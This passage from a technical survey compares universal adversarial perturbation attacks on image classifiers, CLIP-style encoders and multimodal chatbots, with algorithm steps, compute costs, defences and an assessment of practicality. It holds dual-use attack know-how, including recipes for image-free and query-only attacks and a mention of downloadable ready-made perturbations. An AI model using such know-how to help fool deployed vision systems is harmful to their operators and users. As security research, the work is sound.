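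The printed loss contains log(w‖A‖), where w is the weight and A is a layer's activations. This equals log w + log‖A‖, so w would not affect the gradient if it were treated as a constant. Reweighting improved results in most of Lee and colleagues' tests, so their code presumably applies the weight outside the logarithm.

The random transformations in step 4 help only if the samples contain something recognisable. Lee and colleagues found that the transformations lowered fooling rates when applied to the plain artificial pictures of GD-UAP and TRM-UAP, but raised them when applied to samples cropped from the perturbation.

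### What the missing images cost

The table lists white-box fooling rates on ImageNet at the usual bound of 10. AT-UAP also has a version that needs no images and applies its per-image attack to random noise instead.

| Attack | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) | 80.9% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% | no result | |
| GD-UAP with noise (2018) | 87.0% | 71.4% | 63.1% | 64.7% | 37.3% | 64.7% |
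| Class impressions (2018) | 89.0% | 75.3% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Cosine with jigsaws (2021) | 91.1% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% | 84.1% |
| AT-UAP without images (2022) | 96.7% | 82.6% | 94.5% | 92.9% | 73.2% | 88.0% |
| TRM-UAP (2023) | 93.5% | 85.3% | 94.3% | 91.4% | 67.5% | 86.4% |
| PSP-UAP (2025) | 91.8% | 81.4% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| *With 10,000 images:* | | | | | | |
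| 2017 attack | 93.3% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| SGA (2023) | 97.4% | 92.1% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 94.0% | 95.9% |

(The AlexNet rates for *Fast Feature Fool*, GD-UAP and the 2017 attack are for CaffeNet. Zhang, Benz and colleagues list 29.8% for *Fast Feature Fool* on ResNet152, but this seems to be GD-UAP's rate copied into the wrong row.)

In 2017, attacking without images lowered the fooling rate by 12 points on CaffeNet, 22 on GoogLeNet, 31 on VGG16 and 34 on VGG19, an average of 25. In 2025, PSP-UAP, which uses no images, scored an average of 5 points below SGA, which does, on the same four architectures, or 6 points below with ResNet152 included. PSP-UAP also beats the original 2017 attack, which used 10,000 photographs, by more than 7 points on average.

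These gaps compare different algorithms, so they also reflect how good each algorithm is. Three attacks have published rates both with and without photographs, which gives a cleaner measure. The table shows how many percentage points each one lost:

| Attack | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, with noise instead | 4.5 | 12.1 | 14.7 | 10.8 | 29.4 | 14.3 |
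| Cosine, with jigsaws instead | 5.4 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 24.9 | 10.1 |
| AT-UAP, with noise instead | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 18.4 | 6.9 |

The average loss halved between 2018 and 2022, but the loss on ResNet152 was still 18 points. Small samples of photographs also weakened plain gradient ascent most on that network.

Some of the apparent progress on the VGG networks comes from changes in the test setup. Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP in the same setup as TRM-UAP, and its rate on VGG16 rose from 63.1% to 90.0%. On GoogLeNet it fell from 71.4% to 45.9%. TRM-UAP's lead over GD-UAP on VGG16 is therefore 31 points if one uses the published rate and only 4 if one uses the rerun. (Their table gives the rerun's average as 64.65%, but the five rates average 70.88%.)

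PSP-UAP did even better in transfer tests. Lee and colleagues made a perturbation on each of the five networks and tested it on the other four, 20 combinations in all. Averaging their results gives a fooling rate of 70.4% for PSP-UAP, 63.9% for SGA and 60.0% for TRM-UAP. PSP-UAP beat SGA in 14 of the 20 combinations. Its ResNet152 perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 76.0% of images, compared with 64.1% for SGA's.

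PSP-UAP may transfer better than SGA because it rotates, rescales and shuffles its samples, which SGA does not do, rather than because it avoids photographs. TRM-UAP, which also lacks these transformations, transferred less well than SGA. A fair test would apply the same transformations to SGA's photographs.

Results on newer networks are mixed. PSP-UAP fooled ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, on 86.6% of images, but DeiT3, a vision transformer, on only 9.5%. A perturbation made for ConvNeXt-B fooled DeiT3 more often, on 13.9% of images. Lee and colleagues point out that the attack was designed for convolutional networks. They didn't test an attack that uses photographs on DeiT3, so it's unclear how much of the failure comes from the lack of images.

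### Updates and running time

Only the 2021 paper gives a running time. Zhang, Benz and colleagues ran 1,000 updates of the version with photographs in about one minute on a single unnamed graphics processor. The jigsaw version should take about as long, since generating the jigsaw pictures requires very little computing.

TRM-UAP runs for up to 10,000 updates on an RTX 3090 Ti, and PSP-UAP runs for up to 10,000 on an A6000. GD-UAP instead runs until the fooling rate levels off. None of the three papers gives a running time.

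PSP-UAP makes 10,000 updates with ten samples each, for a total of 100,000 gradient passes. Plain gradient ascent makes twice as many in 20 epochs on 10,000 images. SGA ran at about 150 passes per second on VGG16 with batches of ten. At that speed, PSP-UAP would take about 11 minutes, plus the time for the extra forward passes for the weights. Working without photographs therefore doesn't seem to make an attack much slower.

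### How accurate "data-free" is

None of these attacks computes gradients on real photographs, but most of them use photographs for something else:

| Attack | Use of real images |
|---|---|
| GD-UAP | 1,000 Pascal VOC photographs to decide when to stop; the average brightness of the training set for the noise version |
| Cosine with jigsaws | None during crafting; ImageNet validation images to compare the kinds of artificial picture |
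| TRM-UAP | A surrogate collection to decide when to stop |
| PSP-UAP | 1,000 ImageNet training images to choose the transformations and the number of samples |

Mopuri and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect an attacker to have 1,000 unrelated photographs. That seems right, but the attacker could also compute the perturbation from those photographs. Using the cosine loss and heavy cropping, flipping and rotation, Zhang, Benz and colleagues needed only 32 ImageNet photographs to fool VGG16 and VGG19 on 93.5% of images and ResNet50 on 91.8%. With 64 photographs, the rates were 96.0% for VGG16, 94.9% for VGG19 and 91.8% for ResNet50. PSP-UAP, which uses no images, reached 77.6% on ResNet50. So for a white-box attack on ResNet50, 32 suitable photographs help more than all the 2025 refinements to image-free attacks.

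An attacker with no photographs could copy published settings if the target is a well-known network. Liu and colleagues revised the settings in their public code in April 2024 to help others reproduce their results. For an unfamiliar network, the attacker would have to guess. Guessing the temperature, which smooths the class probabilities used for the weights, matters little. Lee and colleagues chose it separately for each network, but using the same value everywhere lowered the white-box rate on ResNet152 only from 85.7% to 84.9%. The choice of layers seems to matter more, and both groups searched for the best cutoffs on each network.

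The weights also contain information about the training set. A network learns its filters from more than a million ImageNet photographs, and those filters determine which patterns produce large activations. Class impressions show this clearly, because the attacker uses the weights to produce pictures that the network recognises as particular classes. PSP-UAP's crops contain similar traces of the training set. These attacks are "data-free" in the sense that the attacker doesn't have to collect photographs to craft the perturbation, but the perturbation still depends on photographs that somebody else collected.

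The attacker may not need all the network's weights. Yan and Tian report that the success rate of their image-free attack fell by only 4% when they used half of the network's linear layers.

### Stripes and checkerboards

Zhang, Benz and colleagues also tested patterns that need no images, network weights or optimisation. They added horizontal stripes, vertical stripes or a checkerboard to ImageNet pictures and measured the accuracy of eight networks. The patterns could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 brightness levels, two and a half times the usual limit.

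| Pattern | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.3% |
| Horizontal stripes | 35.9% |
| Vertical stripes | 32.3% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% |

The checkerboard reduced accuracy to 3.1% on VGG-19 and 2.3% on MobileNet v2, but SENet still classified 50.5% of the pictures correctly. Average accuracy was 25.3%, compared with 31.2% for an earlier per-image attack that trains its own surrogate on a few photographs.

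The paper gives no fooling rates for these patterns. If the networks classified every test picture correctly before the attack, an accuracy of 25.3% would correspond to a fooling rate of 74.7%. The paper also reports no results at the usual bound of 10, so these patterns can't go in the same table as PSP-UAP. A checkerboard that shifts every value by 25.5 is much easier to see than a perturbation within that bound.

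Blurring each picture before adding the checkerboard reduced the average accuracy further, to 20.8%. The combination is not strictly a universal perturbation, because the total change differs from picture to picture.

The checkerboard also disrupted other tasks. The average precision of Faster R-CNN, which locates objects in a picture, fell from 37.0% to 18.3%. For DeepLabV3, which labels every pixel, the overlap between predicted and correct regions fell from 67.4% to 20.3%.

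Repeating a pattern can also strengthen optimised perturbations. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* computes a small tile and repeats it across the whole picture, which raised fooling rates considerably for attacks that use images and for those that don't.

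## When the attacker cannot open the target model

Apart from the fixed stripes and checkerboards, every attack described so far computes its perturbation from a network's weights. An attacker who has the target's weights can do this with a few dozen photographs or none. Without those weights, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate network and hope that it transfers to the target, or submit images to the target and learn from its outputs.

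### Transfer between ImageNet networks

Crafting a perturbation on a surrogate model takes as many images and gradient passes as crafting it on the target, but the perturbation fools the target less often. In their 2017 study, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each network's perturbation on the other networks. The one for VGG-19 fooled every other network on at least 53% of images, which is at least two-thirds of its 77.8% rate on VGG-19 itself.

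Later attacks have higher fooling rates, but the rates still drop when the perturbations are used on another network. On the five usual ImageNet networks, SGA's average falls by 32 percentage points. PSP-UAP, which uses no photographs, averages only about 6 points below SGA when both attacks use the target's weights. By this rough measure, losing access to the weights lowers the fooling rate about five times as much as losing access to photographs.

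These networks are also easy cases for transfer. They are all convolutional, and they all learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs.

### Learning from the target's labels

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, do without a surrogate. Their attack, DUAttack, needs only the top label that the target returns for each picture:

1. Start with v = 0 and collect the target's labels for the clean crafting images.
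2. Pick a random diagonal stripe, which contains one pixel from each column of the picture, in one colour channel.
3. Make two candidates, one by adding a small step along the stripe to v and one by subtracting it. Both steps include momentum from earlier rounds.
4. Scale each candidate to the allowed 2-norm.
5. Submit every crafting image with each candidate added, and keep the candidate that changes more labels.
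6. Return to step 2.

If one candidate changes 210 labels out of 500 and the other changes 230, the attack keeps the second. It therefore learns which of two directions is better, whereas a single gradient pass gives a slope for all 150,528 entries at once. The attack makes up for this with a large number of queries:

2 candidates × 500 images × 1,000 rounds = 1 million queries

Wu and colleagues report the number of images and rounds but not the number of queries. Submitting the same 500 photographs 2,000 times each would take one million queries, which would cost $1,000 if the target's operator charged $1 per 1,000 queries. The operator might also notice the repeated submissions.

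The table shows results on ImageNet with 500 crafting images. The success rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they are not quite fooling rates.

| Attack | Access to VGG16 | Success on VGG16 | Same perturbation on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 attack | weights | 57.8% | 28.3% |
| Singular-vector attack | weights | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| DUAttack | labels only | 77.4% | 43.1% |

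DUAttack beat two attacks that had access to the model's weights, but those two are among the weakest when few images are available. In *Enhancing Generalization*, plain gradient ascent reached 81.7% on VGG16 with 500 images and a similar 2-norm, so a million queries achieved nearly as much as 10,000 gradient passes.

With only 32 images, DUAttack succeeded on more than 50% of pictures on VGG16 and more than 30% on ResNet50. A run with 32 images takes up to 64,000 queries, so using fewer images saves this attacker money.

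The attacker may not have to query the target network. Wu and colleagues used the labels from each of five networks to make a perturbation, then tested each perturbation on all five. Against ResNet50, the perturbation made from its own labels succeeded on 40.9% of pictures, while the one made from VGG16's labels succeeded on 43.1%. Of the five networks, only VGG16 was most vulnerable to its own perturbation. Someone attacking ResNet50 would have done better to run DUAttack on a downloaded copy of VGG16. Perhaps the diagonal stripes disturb convolutional networks in general, as horizontal stripes and checkerboards do, and the labels only refine them.

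In a test on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service, the query-based DUAttack succeeded on 83.1% of pictures, compared with 56.2% for a 2017-style perturbation transferred from a small surrogate. However, Wu and colleagues had deployed the target model themselves, using the handwritten-digit example from an Azure tutorial. The perturbation was also large, with a 2-norm of 4.73 on images of 784 pixels. If pixel values were scaled from 0 to 1, as they presumably were, this is equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 43 of 255 brightness levels.

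### Attacking image-text models

Many newer vision systems rely on CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, or a related model. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embedding of a picture close to that of its caption. To label a picture, the user embeds phrases such as "an image of a dog" and picks the one closest to the picture's embedding. Retrieval similarly finds the closest caption for a picture or the closest picture for a text. A universal perturbation disrupts both tasks by moving pictures' embeddings away from the embeddings of matching text.

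Perturbations transfer poorly between these models. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) ran the SGA attack on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 vision transformer and measured how often it broke caption retrieval. The rate was 92.4% on that model, 38.4% on CLIP with a ResNet50 encoder, 17.8% on CLIP with a larger transformer, and 8.5% on ALBEF, an image-text model trained differently.

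*One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduces C-PGC, an attack for this setting. Like GAP, it trains a generator to produce the pattern, but the generator also receives the captions' embeddings during training. The loss pushes each perturbed picture away from its own captions and towards the captions that differ most from it. Training uses one surrogate and 30,000 captioned photographs for 40 epochs. The pictures are therefore presented 1.2 million times, each time in five sizes, which takes roughly 6 million gradient passes.

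At a bound of 12, C-PGC broke caption retrieval for 90.1% of pictures on its surrogate, ALBEF. The rate was 62.1% on TCL (a close relative of ALBEF), 43.1% on CLIP with a transformer, and 20.5% on X-VLM. At a bound of 4, the attack lost most of its effect.

As with ImageNet classifiers, the kind of photograph mattered less than the choice of surrogate. When Fang and colleagues crafted the perturbation on photographs from Microsoft COCO instead of Flickr30K, the rate fell by 2 points on ALBEF, 3 on TCL and 10 on BLIP, another image-text model. The attacker may also need fewer than 30,000 photographs. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) reports good transfer across models and collections with 1,000 captioned pictures. *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) presents an attack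 that is much faster than C-PGC run for 40 epochs and slightly faster than C-PGC run for two.

Despite the paper's title, C-PGC uses two perturbations, because it also replaces one word in every text. Its success rates are therefore not comparable with those of attacks that only change pictures. Zhang, Bai and Huang's own attack, HRA, replaces a word too, but they measured the two parts separately. These are their rates for caption retrieval, with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate:

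| Target | Image pattern only | Changed word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet50 | 67.4% | 40.5% | 76.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 36.8% | 32.0% | 61.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 28.3% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| TCL | 24.3% | 35.3% | 52.4% |
| ALBEF | 20.3% | 22.7% | 41.0% |

On ALBEF and TCL, the two models outside the CLIP family, the word contributed more to the attack than the image pattern did. An attacker who controls only the images can expect the rates in the first column, which are still well above SGA's 8.5% on ALBEF and 10.0% on TCL.

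HRA improves on plain gradient ascent by taking two trial steps before each update, averaging the gradients there, and combining that average with the current and previous gradients. Zhang, Bai and Huang report that crafting a perturbation took 553 seconds on an NVIDIA L40s graphics card, or 229 seconds without the trial steps. These times can hardly cover the 100 rounds through Flickr30K that the paper's settings imply. With 31,783 pictures, 100 rounds in 229 seconds would require nearly 14,000 gradient passes per second, while DM-UAP managed about 500 on VGG16. If the 229 seconds covered only one round, the speed would be about 140 passes per second, which is much more normal, and a full run may take hours.

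### Many surrogates instead of many images

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, improve transfer by using more surrogates. They draw on 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders from a public library. Computing gradients on all of them at every update would be expensive, so X-Transfer picks a few each time:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 images and add the current v.
2. Give every encoder a priority score and select the highest-scoring ones, 4 out of 16, 8 out of 32 or 16 out of 64.
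3. For each selected encoder, compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and the perturbed images.
4. Move v one step in the direction that lowers the average similarity, and clip it to a bound of 12.

The priority score of encoder i is

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of its similarity, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has selected it, and n is the total number of selections. Suppose n is 5,000. An encoder with a similarity of 0.6 and 400 selections scores 0.81, while one with 0.5 and 100 selections scores 0.91, so the second goes first. The rule favours encoders that still resist the perturbation and encoders that the attack has rarely tried.

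The loss uses no labels or captions. X-Transfer makes one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, which gives about 1,250 updates. The table shows the results on nine encoders that were not among the surrogates. Huang and colleagues measure success as the relative drop in performance, so a fall in accuracy from 70% to 35% counts as 50%.

| Surrogates | Labelling, average of eight collections | Labelling, ImageNet | Finding the caption | Finding the picture |
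|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 surrogate encoders, and going from 32 to 64 hardly helps on ImageNet. The selection rule adds little, since random selection with 16 encoders still averaged 66.9% over the eight collections, only 2.3 points lower. The gain comes mainly from having many different encoders, which are free to download.

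The photographs again mattered less. Crafting the perturbation on Microsoft COCO instead of ImageNet lowered the average from 69.2% to 65.4%. A TRM-UAP perturbation, computed without photographs on the ordinary ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, reached 42.0%, only about 6 points below the result with one CLIP surrogate and all of ImageNet.

None of the nine targets was a surrogate, but some were closely related to one. For example, one target is a larger version of a surrogate, trained on the same data with the same recipe. A private encoder that a company trained on its own data might be harder to attack.

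With 16 surrogates, Huang and colleagues' standard setting took 2.3 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor). Selecting one encoder per update took 0.3 GPU-days, or about seven hours, and worked nearly as well. Selecting all 16 took 8 GPU-days. The standard setting makes about 5 million gradient passes, not many more than DM-UAP's 4.2 million on VGG16, but many of the encoders are larger than VGG16. With 64 surrogates, the count rises to about 20 million. These runs take much longer than the half hour needed for plain gradient ascent on VGG16, but anyone who can rent a few graphics processors for a week could do them.

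### From encoders to chatbots

Models that answer questions about pictures usually pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. Huang and colleagues tested their perturbations on four of these models. With 64 surrogates, caption quality scores fell by 64.1% on BLIP2, 53.3% on OpenFlamingo, 29.6% on LLaVA and 28.6% on MiniGPT-4. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same image encoder, so the difference between them must come from the rest of the system.

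A ready-made perturbation can also be far from the best one for a new kind of model. *LAMP* (2026) introduces a universal attack on models that take several images at once. On one such model, Mantis-CLIP, the attack scored 72.6% for captions and 73.4% for question answering, while X-Transfer scored 23.2% and 29.5%.

An attacker who knows which public encoder a system uses can save a lot of computing by crafting the perturbation on that encoder alone. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that this takes 3.19 hours per perturbation for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 20.42 hours for attacks that compute gradients through the entire model.

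A universal perturbation can affect a commercial model whose weights are secret. The best evidence on deployed systems comes from *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), which describes an attack that uses one perturbation to make commercial chatbots respond to any picture as if it showed a chosen target. On pictures not used for crafting, its success rate exceeded that of the strongest earlier universal attack by 23.7% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19.9% on Google's Gemini 2.0. Because those figures are gains over a baseline, an attacker can't infer from them how often to expect success. Both companies have also released several newer models since then.

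### What defences do to the cost

The easiest defence is to clean every picture before it reaches the model. Fang and colleagues tested several cleaning methods against C-PGC, with ALBEF as the surrogate. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and an averaging filter blurs each pixel with its neighbours. NRP is a network trained to remove perturbations. Diffusion purification adds noise to the picture, then uses an image generator to remove the noise. The table gives the attack's success rates for caption retrieval.

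| Target | No defence | JPEG | Averaging filter | NRP | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 90.1% | 59.3% | 29.1% | 32.3% | 64.3% |
| TCL | 62.1% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 20.2% | 65.2% |
| CLIP, convolutional | 54.4% | 53.5% | 49.7% | 59.7% | 82.3% |
| BLIP | 44.8% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.3% | 70.5% |
| CLIP, transformer | 43.1% | 41.3% | 43.0% | 48.4% | 78.1% |
| X-VLM | 20.5% | 21.7% | 17.9% | 14.6% | 66.1% |

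A simple blur worked about as well as the trained network and took almost no computation. It removed two-thirds of the attack's success on ALBEF but didn't reduce it on the CLIP transformer. JPEG compression was less effective. Some of the attack's remaining success comes from the changed word, which cleaning the image cannot undo.

Diffusion purification raised the attack's success rate on every model except ALBEF. Fang and colleagues explain that it removes texture and meaning that image-text models need. On X-VLM, where the undefended attack succeeded on only a fifth of pictures, the defence itself seems to have caused most of the errors. Diffusion purification is also by far the slowest of these methods, because it runs an image generator on every picture.

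Training the model to resist perturbations shifts the computing burden to the defender. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues' method, which updates the perturbation along with the weights, took only about twice the computing of normal training. That doubling adds little computing for a small classifier but a great deal for an encoder trained on a large part of the web.

Fine-tuning an existing encoder takes less. Huang and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders, TeCoA and FARE, that other researchers had fine-tuned on per-image perturbations with a bound of 2. X-Transfer's perturbation had a bound of 12, yet it lowered labelling performance by just 6.6% on TeCoA and 13.4% on FARE, averaged over the eight collections. On ordinary encoders, the loss was around 70%. Fine-tuning on perturbed images usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures somewhat.

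This protection is weaker against other kinds of perturbation. When Huang and colleagues penalized the perturbation's 2-norm instead of capping the change to each pixel, performance fell by 27.0% on TeCoA and 58.3% on FARE. A universal patch, which covers part of the picture with a visible design, cut performance by about 96% on both, the same as on undefended encoders. Defending against faint patterns may therefore lead attackers to use visible ones.

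Wu and colleagues found a similar limit on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with JPEG compression, smoothing, another form of image cleaning, or perturbed training images. Training on perturbed images worked best, but a perturbation with a 2-norm of 8 still cut accuracy to about 50%. For images this small, with values from 0 to 1, that norm is equivalent to shifting every entry by 37 brightness levels, far more than the usual 8 or 10.

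### Is the attack practical?

Huang and colleagues call universal perturbations a realistic threat because anyone can download dozens of encoders and craft a pattern that works on systems the attacker cannot open. They have also published a collection of perturbations that a user can apply with a few lines of code. An attacker targeting a system built on a CLIP-like encoder can take a pattern from this collection instead of crafting one, and so needs no photographs, surrogate or graphics processor.

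The opposing view is that the main obstacle is applying the perturbation, not crafting it. To use a faint pattern, the attacker has to change the pixels after the camera takes the picture and before the model processes it. This is easy for someone uploading pictures to a website but hard for someone trying to confuse a passing car. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls universal perturbations a particularly severe threat, but it considers an attacker who puts physical patches on roadside structures and may not know which model the car uses. A patch has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light, and tests of faint digital patterns provide little evidence of whether it will.

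The attacker gets some help even in the black-box tests. Zhang, Bai and Huang resize the perturbation to fit each target's input before adding it, as do Huang and colleagues. But a real service may crop, shrink and compress an upload in ways the attacker can't see. Image size alone can matter a lot, as the jigsaw attack's weaker results on smaller pictures showed.

Someone who can upload altered pictures can usually also compute a separate perturbation for each one on a surrogate. At 20 gradient passes per picture, a per-image attack on one surrogate would have to process about a million pictures before it used as much computing as X-Transfer with 64 surrogates. Crafting a universal perturbation therefore saves no computing for a few thousand pictures. It is worthwhile for very large numbers of pictures, or when the attacker has to alter them instantly, for example with malicious software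 inside a camera. If the attacker downloads a finished universal perturbation, applying it takes less computing than a per-image attack, even for a single picture.

Reusing one pattern also lets a defender recover it by averaging many attacked pictures pixel by pixel, which blurs the photographs together but leaves the pattern. Pixel values in ImageNet typically vary by about 57 brightness levels from picture to picture, so averaging 10,000 pictures leaves noise of about 0.6 levels, far less than a pattern of 10 or 12. The defender could then subtract the pattern or block pictures that contain it. A per-image attack doesn't leave a shared pattern to recover this way. However, the defender has to know which pictures to average, and an attacker could rotate among several patterns.

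Judging by the published evidence, the number of photographs needed is the attacker's smallest problem. The most exposed systems are probably those that accept uploads, use a public encoder or one closely related to it, and have not been trained to resist perturbations. None of the published tests described here comes close to a working attack with a faint universal pattern on a system that has a private encoder and takes images only from its own camera.
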